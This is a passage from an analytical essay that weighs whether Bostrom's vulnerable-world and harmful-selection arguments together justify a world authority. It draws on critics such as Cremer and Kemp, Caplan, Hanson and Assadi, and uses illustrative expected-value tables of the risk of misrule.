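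These cases come from regimes that punished opinions, and Bostrom's argument supports policing only acts that almost everyone condemns. A limited system might do much less damage if people believed in the limits. But the public could not easily check what the software counted as suspicious, and people who were unsure would have reason to be cautious. The system would also attract the wrong staff, because someone who could no longer build a weapon unnoticed might instead seek a job in the agency that watches everybody.

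A tax office would need less intimate information about humans, because it deals with what they own and buy, not what they say. The difference would be smaller for digital minds, because an inspector might have to examine the mind itself to find out what it had outsourced.

The two remedies also conflict. Selection suppression is supposed to protect humour, play, friendship and other activities that don't help anyone get ahead. If constant surveillance makes people cautious and conventional, a government that relies on it to prevent attacks could damage the activities its tax policy subsidizes.

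### Who speaks for humanity

In international relations, "securitization" means presenting a problem as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, discuss the security scholar Nathan Sears's proposal to apply this thinking to humanity as a whole, and they regard Bostrom's hypothesis as its most dramatic example so far.

One objection to preventive policing rests on the difference between a threat and a risk. A threat is close and has a direct cause, such as an army at the border, while a risk is a set of conditions that might lead to harm one day. If governments may use emergency powers against risks, they can keep those powers indefinitely, because such conditions will always exist. Bostrom's standby surveillance system, for example, has no natural end date.

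Their other concern is who decides. Humanity cannot speak for itself, so someone has to speak for it, and those who spoke for humanity or civilization in the past often excluded peoples they called savages. Hobson and Corry fear that emergency measures would serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Bostrom does little to address this fear, because he accepts that a single dominant superpower could provide the necessary governance.

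Cremer and Kemp add a historical argument about the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to reassert their authority. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and it allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecution. The development of nuclear weapons led to unprecedented secrecy and left one person with the power to launch them. President Nixon once boasted that he could pick up a telephone and seventy million people would be dead within twenty-five minutes.

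They also cite a study of natural disasters, which found that more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers controlled for each disaster's severity and size. This may not show that emergency powers cause deaths, because a government that handles a disaster badly may use more of them.

Some criticism of Bostrom misreads him. Cremer and Kemp call the Panopticon his "preferred solution", though he gives no overall verdict on it. When the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* treated his proposal as a cure for every danger, a reader pointed out that Bostrom discusses the drawbacks, and the author conceded that the wording was sloppy. Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry also misunderstand Bostrom, because the measures he discusses are proportionate to the threat. But Cremer and Kemp's point is partly that politicians could use the paper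 in ways Bostrom never intended, and ambitious politicians could mistake it for a recommendation just as careful readers have.

Bostrom replies that a careful early system might pre-empt one built in panic. Cremer and Kemp's example of the Patriot Act supports this reply, because it shows what legislators may accept within weeks of an attack. But in their nuclear example, the president's power to launch survived long periods of calm, which supports Bostrom's critics by showing that governments do not reliably give up emergency powers when they have time to reflect.

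The critics' worry about emergencies is weaker against the selection argument than against the vulnerable world argument, but their worry about values is stronger. A process that takes centuries is unlikely to frighten a parliament into passing a law in 45 days. Digital minds that doubled in number every few days might, so governments would probably write better rules on copying before such minds existed. But governments that wrote rules early would be settling questions about consciousness that nobody can yet answer.

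Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study catastrophes separately from the question of which futures are good, because people agree more easily about human extinction than about what humanity should become. Almost everyone wants to prevent mass murder, but harmful selection is a danger only given a view about which lives are worth having, and Cremer and Kemp think Bostrom's view is unusual. Under his early definition of existential risk, even a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years would count as a catastrophe if it made no major technological progress. People who would call that society a success might stop harmful selection by keeping society static, which Bostrom rejects.

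They suggest starting with futures that most ethical views would reject, instead of agreeing on the best one. Applied to selection, this would give an authority a much narrower task. It might have a mandate to prevent a world without conscious beings, but no power to decide whether a mind that loves non-stop work is living well. It would still need a way to tell which minds are conscious.

### Extreme cases and bad law

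Hanson applies the warning that "bad cases make bad law" to policies that governments design around unlikely disasters. On Overcoming Bias, he added that existing institutions seem to handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and suggested studying the policy world's response to extreme predictions about nanotechnology. He wanted researchers to look for unfamiliar dangers of governance as well as unfamiliar benefits. His priority is to improve how institutions work, so that more governance would bring its benefits with fewer drawbacks.

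Caplan offers a historical reason for similar caution. Few of the problems that totalitarian movements called intolerable proved to be, and their solutions were often worse. Countries that did little about poverty in the twentieth century often became rich through gradual growth, while countries that waged "total war" on it often starved. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to transform the Chinese economy, killed 30 million people. The scenario that frightens Caplan most is that exaggerated fears of doom lead to a world government that is itself a catastrophe.

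These examples show that drastic remedies can be disastrous, but poverty is not a good comparison for an easily made plague, because a country can survive poverty while it waits for growth. Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, so he and Bostrom disagree largely about how often such claims of doom are true. The past can't settle this, because only people whose civilization has survived can look back on it.

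Delaying a world authority is less risky when the threat is harmful selection, at least while selection is slow. A 1 per cent growth advantage takes centuries to matter much, and governments could use the first century to find out whether the advantage was real. Hanson's warning is therefore a good reason not to build a world authority now to restrain human families and firms. Waiting would be much riskier once minds could copy themselves in days.

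### Narrower controls

People who reject a world authority can still support controls on particular dangers. Cremer and Kemp ask why Bostrom prefers to speed up some technologies and slow down others, which requires good predictions and precise regulation, when governments could simply ban the worst ones. They mention weather modification, which the United States used during the Vietnam War to try to lengthen the monsoon season and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention prohibited the hostile use of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research.

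This shows that states can give up a technology without a world government. It is a relatively easy case, though, because a programme to change the weather needs a state's resources, while a biological attack might not. Bans also work less well when a weapon gives its owner a large advantage. Cremer and Kemp reply that such an advantage does not always decide which technologies people adopt. Early coal-fired steam engines were less reliable and efficient than water mills, but factory owners adopted them because they could be used in towns, where labour was plentiful.

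Ćirković's map of dangerous technologies could help governments choose what to ban. It may suit harmful selection better than weapons, because a map of technologies that speed up selection would help a lone attacker much less than a map of easy weapons would. The map might also be short, since its most important entries would be the copying of minds and the standards that let parts of minds work together. A treaty on those few technologies would be far narrower than a tax on every way of life. But each state would still have a strong reason to cheat, because a state that copied workers freely could soon outgrow the others.

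Ćirković also favours settling space, where people could test risky technologies far from the rest of civilization. Distance would protect settlers from most disasters on Earth, so settling space is a good defence against many black balls. But it could worsen the harmful selection that Bostrom also warns about, since Hanson's colonists compete hardest at the frontier, where nobody controls them.

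### Defence as an answer to both

Strong defence, one of Assadi's three ways to avoid an evolutionary future, is the only alternative to a world authority that could in principle answer both arguments. If vaccines, air filters and shelters made attacks ineffective, the police would not need to stop every attacker in advance. If no state could destroy another by striking first, a government would have less reason to try. Small communities that could not be conquered could keep slow and valuable ways of life, however fast their neighbours grew.

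Separation alone could keep deaths below Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent if strongholds were small enough. Suppose that humanity lives in 80,000 strongholds of 100,000 people each, that one person in a million is willing to attack, and that each attack destroys only the attacker's own stronghold. About 9.5 per cent of strongholds would contain an attacker. If every attack succeeded, 760 million people would die, which would be horrifying but below the threshold. With strongholds of a million people, 63 per cent would be lost. To stay below the threshold under these assumptions, each stronghold would need fewer than about 160,000 people.

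The example is artificial, since people trade, travel and breathe the same air. Each new generation would bring new attackers, so strongholds would still need some police. But if those police made too many false accusations, people could leave for a better-run stronghold, which nobody could do under a single world authority. The danger of permanent misrule would also be smaller, because one bad government would not control everybody.

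Defence fails against some vulnerabilities. It does little if millions of independent communities overheat the same atmosphere, and nothing if a physics experiment destroys the planet. Engineered diseases are also hard to defend against, because a defence against all of them would have to work against diseases that nobody had seen, while an attacker would need to find only one gap.

The difficulty with harmful selection is that the gap between a stronghold and a faster-growing rival keeps widening. If the two start equal and the rival grows 1 per cent a year faster, it will be about 150 times richer after 500 years and 22,000 times richer after 1,000. The stronghold is safe only if defence remains cheap enough for it to withstand an attacker with that much more to spend. Physical limits on growth might stop the gap from widening, and great distances in space might make attacks impractical,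 but both are guesses about technologies that nobody has built.

Even a perfect defence would leave two parts of the selection problem unsolved. Competition would continue inside each stronghold, which would need its own taxes and limits on copying. Competitors outside could also take most of the universe's resources, which Bostrom would count as a disaster even if every stronghold stayed safe.

Strong defence would protect bad governments too. Caplan expects isolated tyrannies to fall eventually because their neighbours outgrow and overwhelm them, but they could not overwhelm one with impregnable defences. The example of freer neighbours might still demoralize the tyrant's officials, if the officials were allowed to see it.

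## Whether combining the arguments strengthens the case for centralization

Someone who accepts both of Bostrom's arguments, and who doubts that strong defence will ever be possible, has two reasons to want a world authority, which usually make a better case than one. But the authority would also have a second task, which may make it more dangerous.

### Two reasons and one risk

A world authority might become a tyranny whatever its purpose. If people accept that risk to prevent mass destruction, they may not have to accept it again to control harmful selection.

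Caplan guesses that a world government would carry a 25 per cent risk of lasting totalitarianism. On that figure, an authority that removes one equally bad danger is worth having only if the probability of that danger exceeds 25 per cent. If it removes two such dangers that are equally likely and independent, the probability of each has to exceed only about 13.4 per cent, because the chance of escaping both is then 0.866 × 0.866, or 75 per cent. A person who put each danger at 20 per cent could therefore reject a world authority for either purpose alone and still support one that served both.

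The same reasoning extends to other problems. *Singleton*, an online essay on world government, argues that a world government would improve the response to nuclear war, pandemics, synthetic biology and AI, with stable tyranny as the "one important exception". Jebari and Adler add asteroids, citing the astronomer Carl Sagan's argument that a system for deflecting them would increase the risk of extinction unless global institutions first built trust between countries.

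There is also reason to be cautious about combining the arguments. If every new problem strengthened the case for a world authority and none made that authority more dangerous, a long enough list of problems would justify almost any government.

### What the second task costs

A world authority could begin to misrule in any year, so the total risk of misrule grows the longer the authority lasts. Controlling selection would probably take much longer than guarding against one weapon, so it would expose the world to this risk for longer. Anyone who captured an authority that did both jobs would control the police, the tax office and the copying of minds.

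The two arguments together could also help make a temporary world authority permanent, which should worry people who want only a temporary one. An emergency could persuade nearly everyone to create the authority. When the emergency ended, the authority's leaders could cite the need to suppress harmful selection as a reason to keep it, although most people might never have agreed to a world authority for that purpose.

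### An illustrative model

A simple calculation shows how these considerations interact. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. A good future has a value of 1 and any disaster a value of 0, so the expected value is the probability of a good future. The assumptions are:

- Without an authority, the chance of devastation is 10 per cent. If civilization survives that, it has a 10 per cent chance of ruin by harmful selection.
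- An authority completely removes any danger it deals with.
- An authority has a 0.2 per cent chance of going bad in its first year. If it ever goes bad, all value is lost.

With no authority, the expected value is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. An authority that lasts 50 years can solve the problem of devastation if people develop lasting defences in that time, but it doesn't solve the problem of selection. Its chance of not going bad is 0.998⁵⁰, or about 0.905, so the expected value is 0.905 × 0.9, or about 0.814.

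An authority that lasts 1,000 years deals with both dangers, but if its yearly risk of going bad stays at 0.2 per cent, its chance of staying good throughout is only 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.135. The last case is a permanent authority whose yearly risk starts at 0.2 per cent and halves every 50 years. Its chance of never going bad is about 0.819.

| Arrangement | Both dangers | Devastation only | Selection only |
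|---|---|---|---|
| No authority | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50 years | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 |
| 1,000 years, constant risk | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Permanent, risk halves every 50 years | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.819 |

The permanent authority lowers the expected value from 0.90 to 0.819 if only one of the dangers exists, but it is the best of the four arrangements if both do. Combining the arguments can therefore justify an authority that neither could justify alone.

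Combining the arguments makes a difference, though, only if the permanent authority's total risk of going bad is between 10 and 19 per cent. Below that range either argument would be enough alone, and above it both together would fail. The risk is about 18 per cent, which is within the range but close to its upper limit.

If Caplan's 25 per cent estimate is right, the combined case fails. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by 80,000 Hours, considers his overall estimate of 5 per cent, which doesn't assume a world government, much too high. Someone who reduced the 25 per cent in proportion might conclude that one argument alone would justify centralization.

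The permanent authority's advantage over having no authority is also tiny. It would disappear if the authority's second task raised the starting risk from 0.2 to just over 0.21 per cent a year.

### Whether misrule becomes less likely with time

The 1,000-year authority does so badly because its yearly risk never falls. The next table shows the value of a permanent authority that solves both problems and starts with the same yearly risk, for different rates at which that risk falls.

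| Time for the yearly risk to halve | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 0.905 |
| 50 years | 0.819 |
| 100 years | 0.670 |
| 200 years | 0.449 |
| Never | Falls towards 0 |

An authority whose risk declines over time beats both the 50-year authority and no authority only if its yearly risk halves at least every 51 years or so. If the risk declines more slowly, the authority may be certain to go bad eventually. Suppose the yearly risk falls to a half of its starting level after 50 years, a third after 100 and a quarter after 150. The authority then has about a 74 per cent chance of staying good for 1,000 years and a 37 per cent chance for a million, and the chance keeps falling towards zero over longer periods.

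A commenter on Overcoming Bias made a similar calculation in reply to Hanson's worry that a world government might deliberately destroy humanity. If the yearly risk equalled an individual's risk of suicide, 13.42 in 100,000, the chance of avoiding this outcome would be 98.67 per cent over a century but only 26 per cent over 10,000 years. Another commenter objected that governments don't change at random, and that a well-designed one would resist such impulses.

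There are some reasons to expect the risk to fall. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that better surveillance could expose groups plotting a coup. It adds that under a global government, with no competing states and with AI helping to preserve it, a world constitution could last for an extremely long time. Several international relations theorists also expect a unified world to be stable. The political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks only a world state could be stable, because only it could guarantee every person and group the recognition they want.

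Other reasons weigh against centralization. Assadi cites Hanson's idea of "rot", the tendency of organisms, legal systems, software and firms to deteriorate with age. A world government might deteriorate too, with no competitors to expose its failings. Bostrom mentions bureaucratic sclerosis and political drift, and the Cato Institute essay argues that voter ignorance would be worse under a world government than under a national one. *Against the Empire* (2008), a paper on advanced civilizations, suggests that the danger of global totalitarianism may grow as humanity approaches a "posthuman" stage.

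Surveillance that stops conspirators from overthrowing a good constitution would also stop reformers from overthrowing a bad one. The risk of misrule can fall almost to zero only if the authority becomes almost impossible to change. This is a form of lock-in, and it would make any mistake in the founding constitution permanent. A 5 per cent chance of a ruinous mistake at the start would reduce the value of the permanent authority from 0.819 to 0.778, below that of no authority.

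The model understates the case for the authority in one respect, because it treats devastation and selection as dangers that the world faces only once. If Ord's one-in-six risk instead recurs every century, the world has a 16 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years without an authority, close to the 13.5 per cent chance with an authority whose risk is constant. If both risks fall with time, the better arrangement is the one with the smaller total risk, and nobody knows which that is.

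### Relaxing the other assumptions

Each row of this table changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Change | No authority | 50 years | Permanent, falling risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| Devastation destroys only half of all value | 0.855 | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| Selection destroys only half | 0.855 | 0.860 | 0.819 |
| Misrule destroys only half | 0.81 | 0.862 | 0.909 |
| The authority halves dangers instead of removing them | 0.81 | 0.774 | 0.739 |
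| Both dangers strike the same civilizations | 0.90 | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| Creating the authority brings a 2 per cent risk of ruinous war | 0.81 | 0.798 | 0.802 |

How bad each disaster would be depends on what people value. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, after which civilization could recover. Someone who cares mostly about the distant future may therefore regard devastation as a smaller loss than permanent tyranny or ruin by harmful selection. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today will see mass death as an enormous loss but may give little weight to harmful selection, which takes centuries. Neither gives full weight to both dangers, so the combined case is weaker for each of them than for someone who does.

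The distinction also affects which powers the authority needs. Jebari and Adler think that terrorist attacks and small wars are unlikely to cause extinction and that the main danger is war between great powers. If they are right, an authority that prevented such wars could remove much of the extinction risk without watching every citizen.

The permanent authority has to remove about 95 per cent of both dangers to do better than no authority. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that political unity would achieve this. He argues that a government responsible for all of humanity would have about 20 times as much incentive to prevent extinction as the United States, which has 4.2 per cent of the world's people. He thinks this isn't enough to reassure anyone who considers the risk high. Jebari and Adler reply that world governance would reduce the risk mainly by ending war and military competition,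 whatever its leaders cared about. Their reply applies much better to arms races than to lone attackers or harmful selection.

The remedies could also interfere with each other. Bostrom notes that global coordination might make effective national policing less likely, or vice versa, so either remedy could in theory leave civilization more vulnerable.

The two dangers may threaten the same civilizations. Suppose that one civilization in ten cooperates so badly that it would suffer both disasters, while the other nine would suffer neither. The two dangers together would then ruin no more civilizations than either would alone, and nine in ten would have a good future without an authority. A 50-year authority would save the tenth from devastation, but harmful selection would ruin it later, and all ten would be exposed to misrule.

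The link could also run in the other direction, since a civilization that survived by scattering through space might face more harmful selection than one that stayed at home. If survival raised the chance of ruin by selection to 20 per cent, the value without an authority would fall to 0.72, compared with 0.819 for the permanent authority.

If creating the permanent authority had a 1 per cent chance of causing a ruinous war, that would be enough to cancel its advantage. For the 50-year authority, a 0.5 per cent chance would be enough. The risk depends on how the authority arises. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes two main possibilities. One country or coalition could grow more powerful than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers could agree to stronger institutions to manage very rapid technological change.

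Assadi shows that even great economic superiority might not allow a peaceful takeover, because a group of countries with 5 per cent of world output could have considerable leverage over the countries producing the other 95 per cent if it had nuclear weapons. The international relations scholar John Mearsheimer also doubts the peaceful route, because he expects states to see global institutions as tools of the powerful and refuse to submit to them.

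Bostrom accepts that creating a singleton by force could be damaging and risky, but adds that trying to prevent one could be too. If a dominant power is about to emerge anyway, the relevant comparison is between that power and a planned authority.

### Whether the arguments are independent evidence

The calculation so far assumes that both dangers are real. But a reader's belief in them may come largely from Bostrom. In his post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson noted Bostrom's steady interest in problems that more governance could solve.

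Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the world needs a central authority, and that a persuasive argument for one is twice as likely to appear if the world does need it. One such argument should raise the probability to about 18 per cent, and a second, independent one to about 31 per cent. But if an author looking for such arguments would have found the second whether or not the world needed an authority, the probability should stay at 18 per cent.

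Bostrom made both arguments. This is a good reason not to count them as independent evidence, but it doesn't refute either of them. Readers can check the growth arithmetic themselves, but they rely much more on Bostrom's judgement for his estimate that one person in a million would destroy civilization, or for his suspicion that conscious minds might prove inefficient.

Hanson wants more people to look for future problems that a world government would make worse. If they did, they might find arguments against centralization as striking as Bostrom's argument for it.

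Other writers have reached similar conclusions for different reasons. In 1947 the political theorist James Burnham argued that nuclear weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilization or to a world empire that controlled them all. Nearly eighty years later, neither has happened. Wendt guesses that a world state will emerge within about 200 years, partly because of such weapons and partly because of the desire for recognition. But he argues that a world state is inevitable, which is little evidence that the world needs one.

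Hanson may provide the best independent support for the selection argument. He expects competition to shape future values but distrusts world government, so a preference for world government can't explain his belief. But he and Bostrom commented on each other's drafts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be.

Both arguments also rely on the premise that powerful, independent actors can't reliably cooperate when they could gain by cheating. If future negotiators became much better at making binding agreements, both arguments would be much weaker. So if that premise is wrong, adding the second argument does little to support the case for a world authority.

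### Whether anyone could stop harmful selection

Assadi gives two reasons for caution about trying to stop value erosion, the loss of most of the future's potential value through competition. One is that it may be intractable. He defines tractability as the difference between the risk if nobody acts and the risk after the best effort that people could reasonably make:

Tractability = P(value erosion) − P(value erosion, given an effort)

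He suspects that the difference is small compared with the difference for more acute risks, because he doubts that good decisions can do much against competition. He also notes that choosing the future would require extensive knowledge of the long-run effects of different actions, which people may never have.

If the best effort reduced the risk of ruin by selection only from 10 to 9 per cent, the permanent authority would be worth about 0.745, much less than having no authority, even if it still removed all risk of devastation.

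A supporter of a singleton could reply that competition is what makes decisions ineffective, and a singleton would have no competitors. But rival states would first have to create it, and each would face competitive pressure when deciding whether to give up its power. Assadi's doubt therefore applies more to founding an authority than to what it could do afterwards.

Assadi's other reason is that the effort may increase other risks, above all the risk of global tyranny. In a footnote he adds that a world government would have long-run benefits, such as reducing the dangers described in Bostrom's 2019 paper. He therefore recognizes that one institution could serve both purposes, but he doesn't consider this decisive. He suggests that promoting coordination between independent states may be more promising than promoting a world government.

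### The difference in urgency

The two arguments also have different implications for timing. Bostrom leaves open what the selection argument implies for policy today, but in the vulnerable world argument he thinks policing may have to be in place before a dangerous invention appears.

Jebari and Adler expect a world system of governance to emerge within a few centuries, if it emerges at all. They cite, for instance, the growth of world trade from about 25 per cent of global output in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022. A system that arrived in 200 years would be much too late to prevent a plague that anyone could make in 2040, but probably early enough to restrain competition between families or firms, where a small advantage takes centuries to matter.

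The difference suggests doing the two jobs one after the other. Suppose the world creates a 50-year authority now to deal with devastation, lets it lapse, and creates a permanent one to control selection 50 years later. If the risk of misrule has continued to halve every 50 years, the permanent authority starts with a risk of 0.05 per cent a year. The expected value is then about 0.861, compared with 0.819 for a single authority that does both jobs from the beginning.

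The advantage disappears if people can learn to prevent misrule only by running a world authority. If the second authority had to start at 0.2 per cent like the first, the plan would be worth only about 0.741. The plan works best if people can learn from national governments and narrower international bodies how to prevent misrule by a powerful institution. If the world failed to create the second authority, the value would still be about 0.814, slightly more than if there had never been a world authority.

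*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists questions that such a plan would have to answer, including how to reach a state with no significant yearly risk of extinction, how to avoid lock-in or authoritarianism, and how little intervention in other countries would be enough to keep the world stable.

The plan fails if digital minds that copy themselves arrive during the gap, because competition between them could become irreversible within months, long before the second authority existed. A world that expected such minds soon would need rules on copying immediately. Those rules would be much narrower than a permanent power over every way of life, but enforcing them might still require much of the same control over computers.
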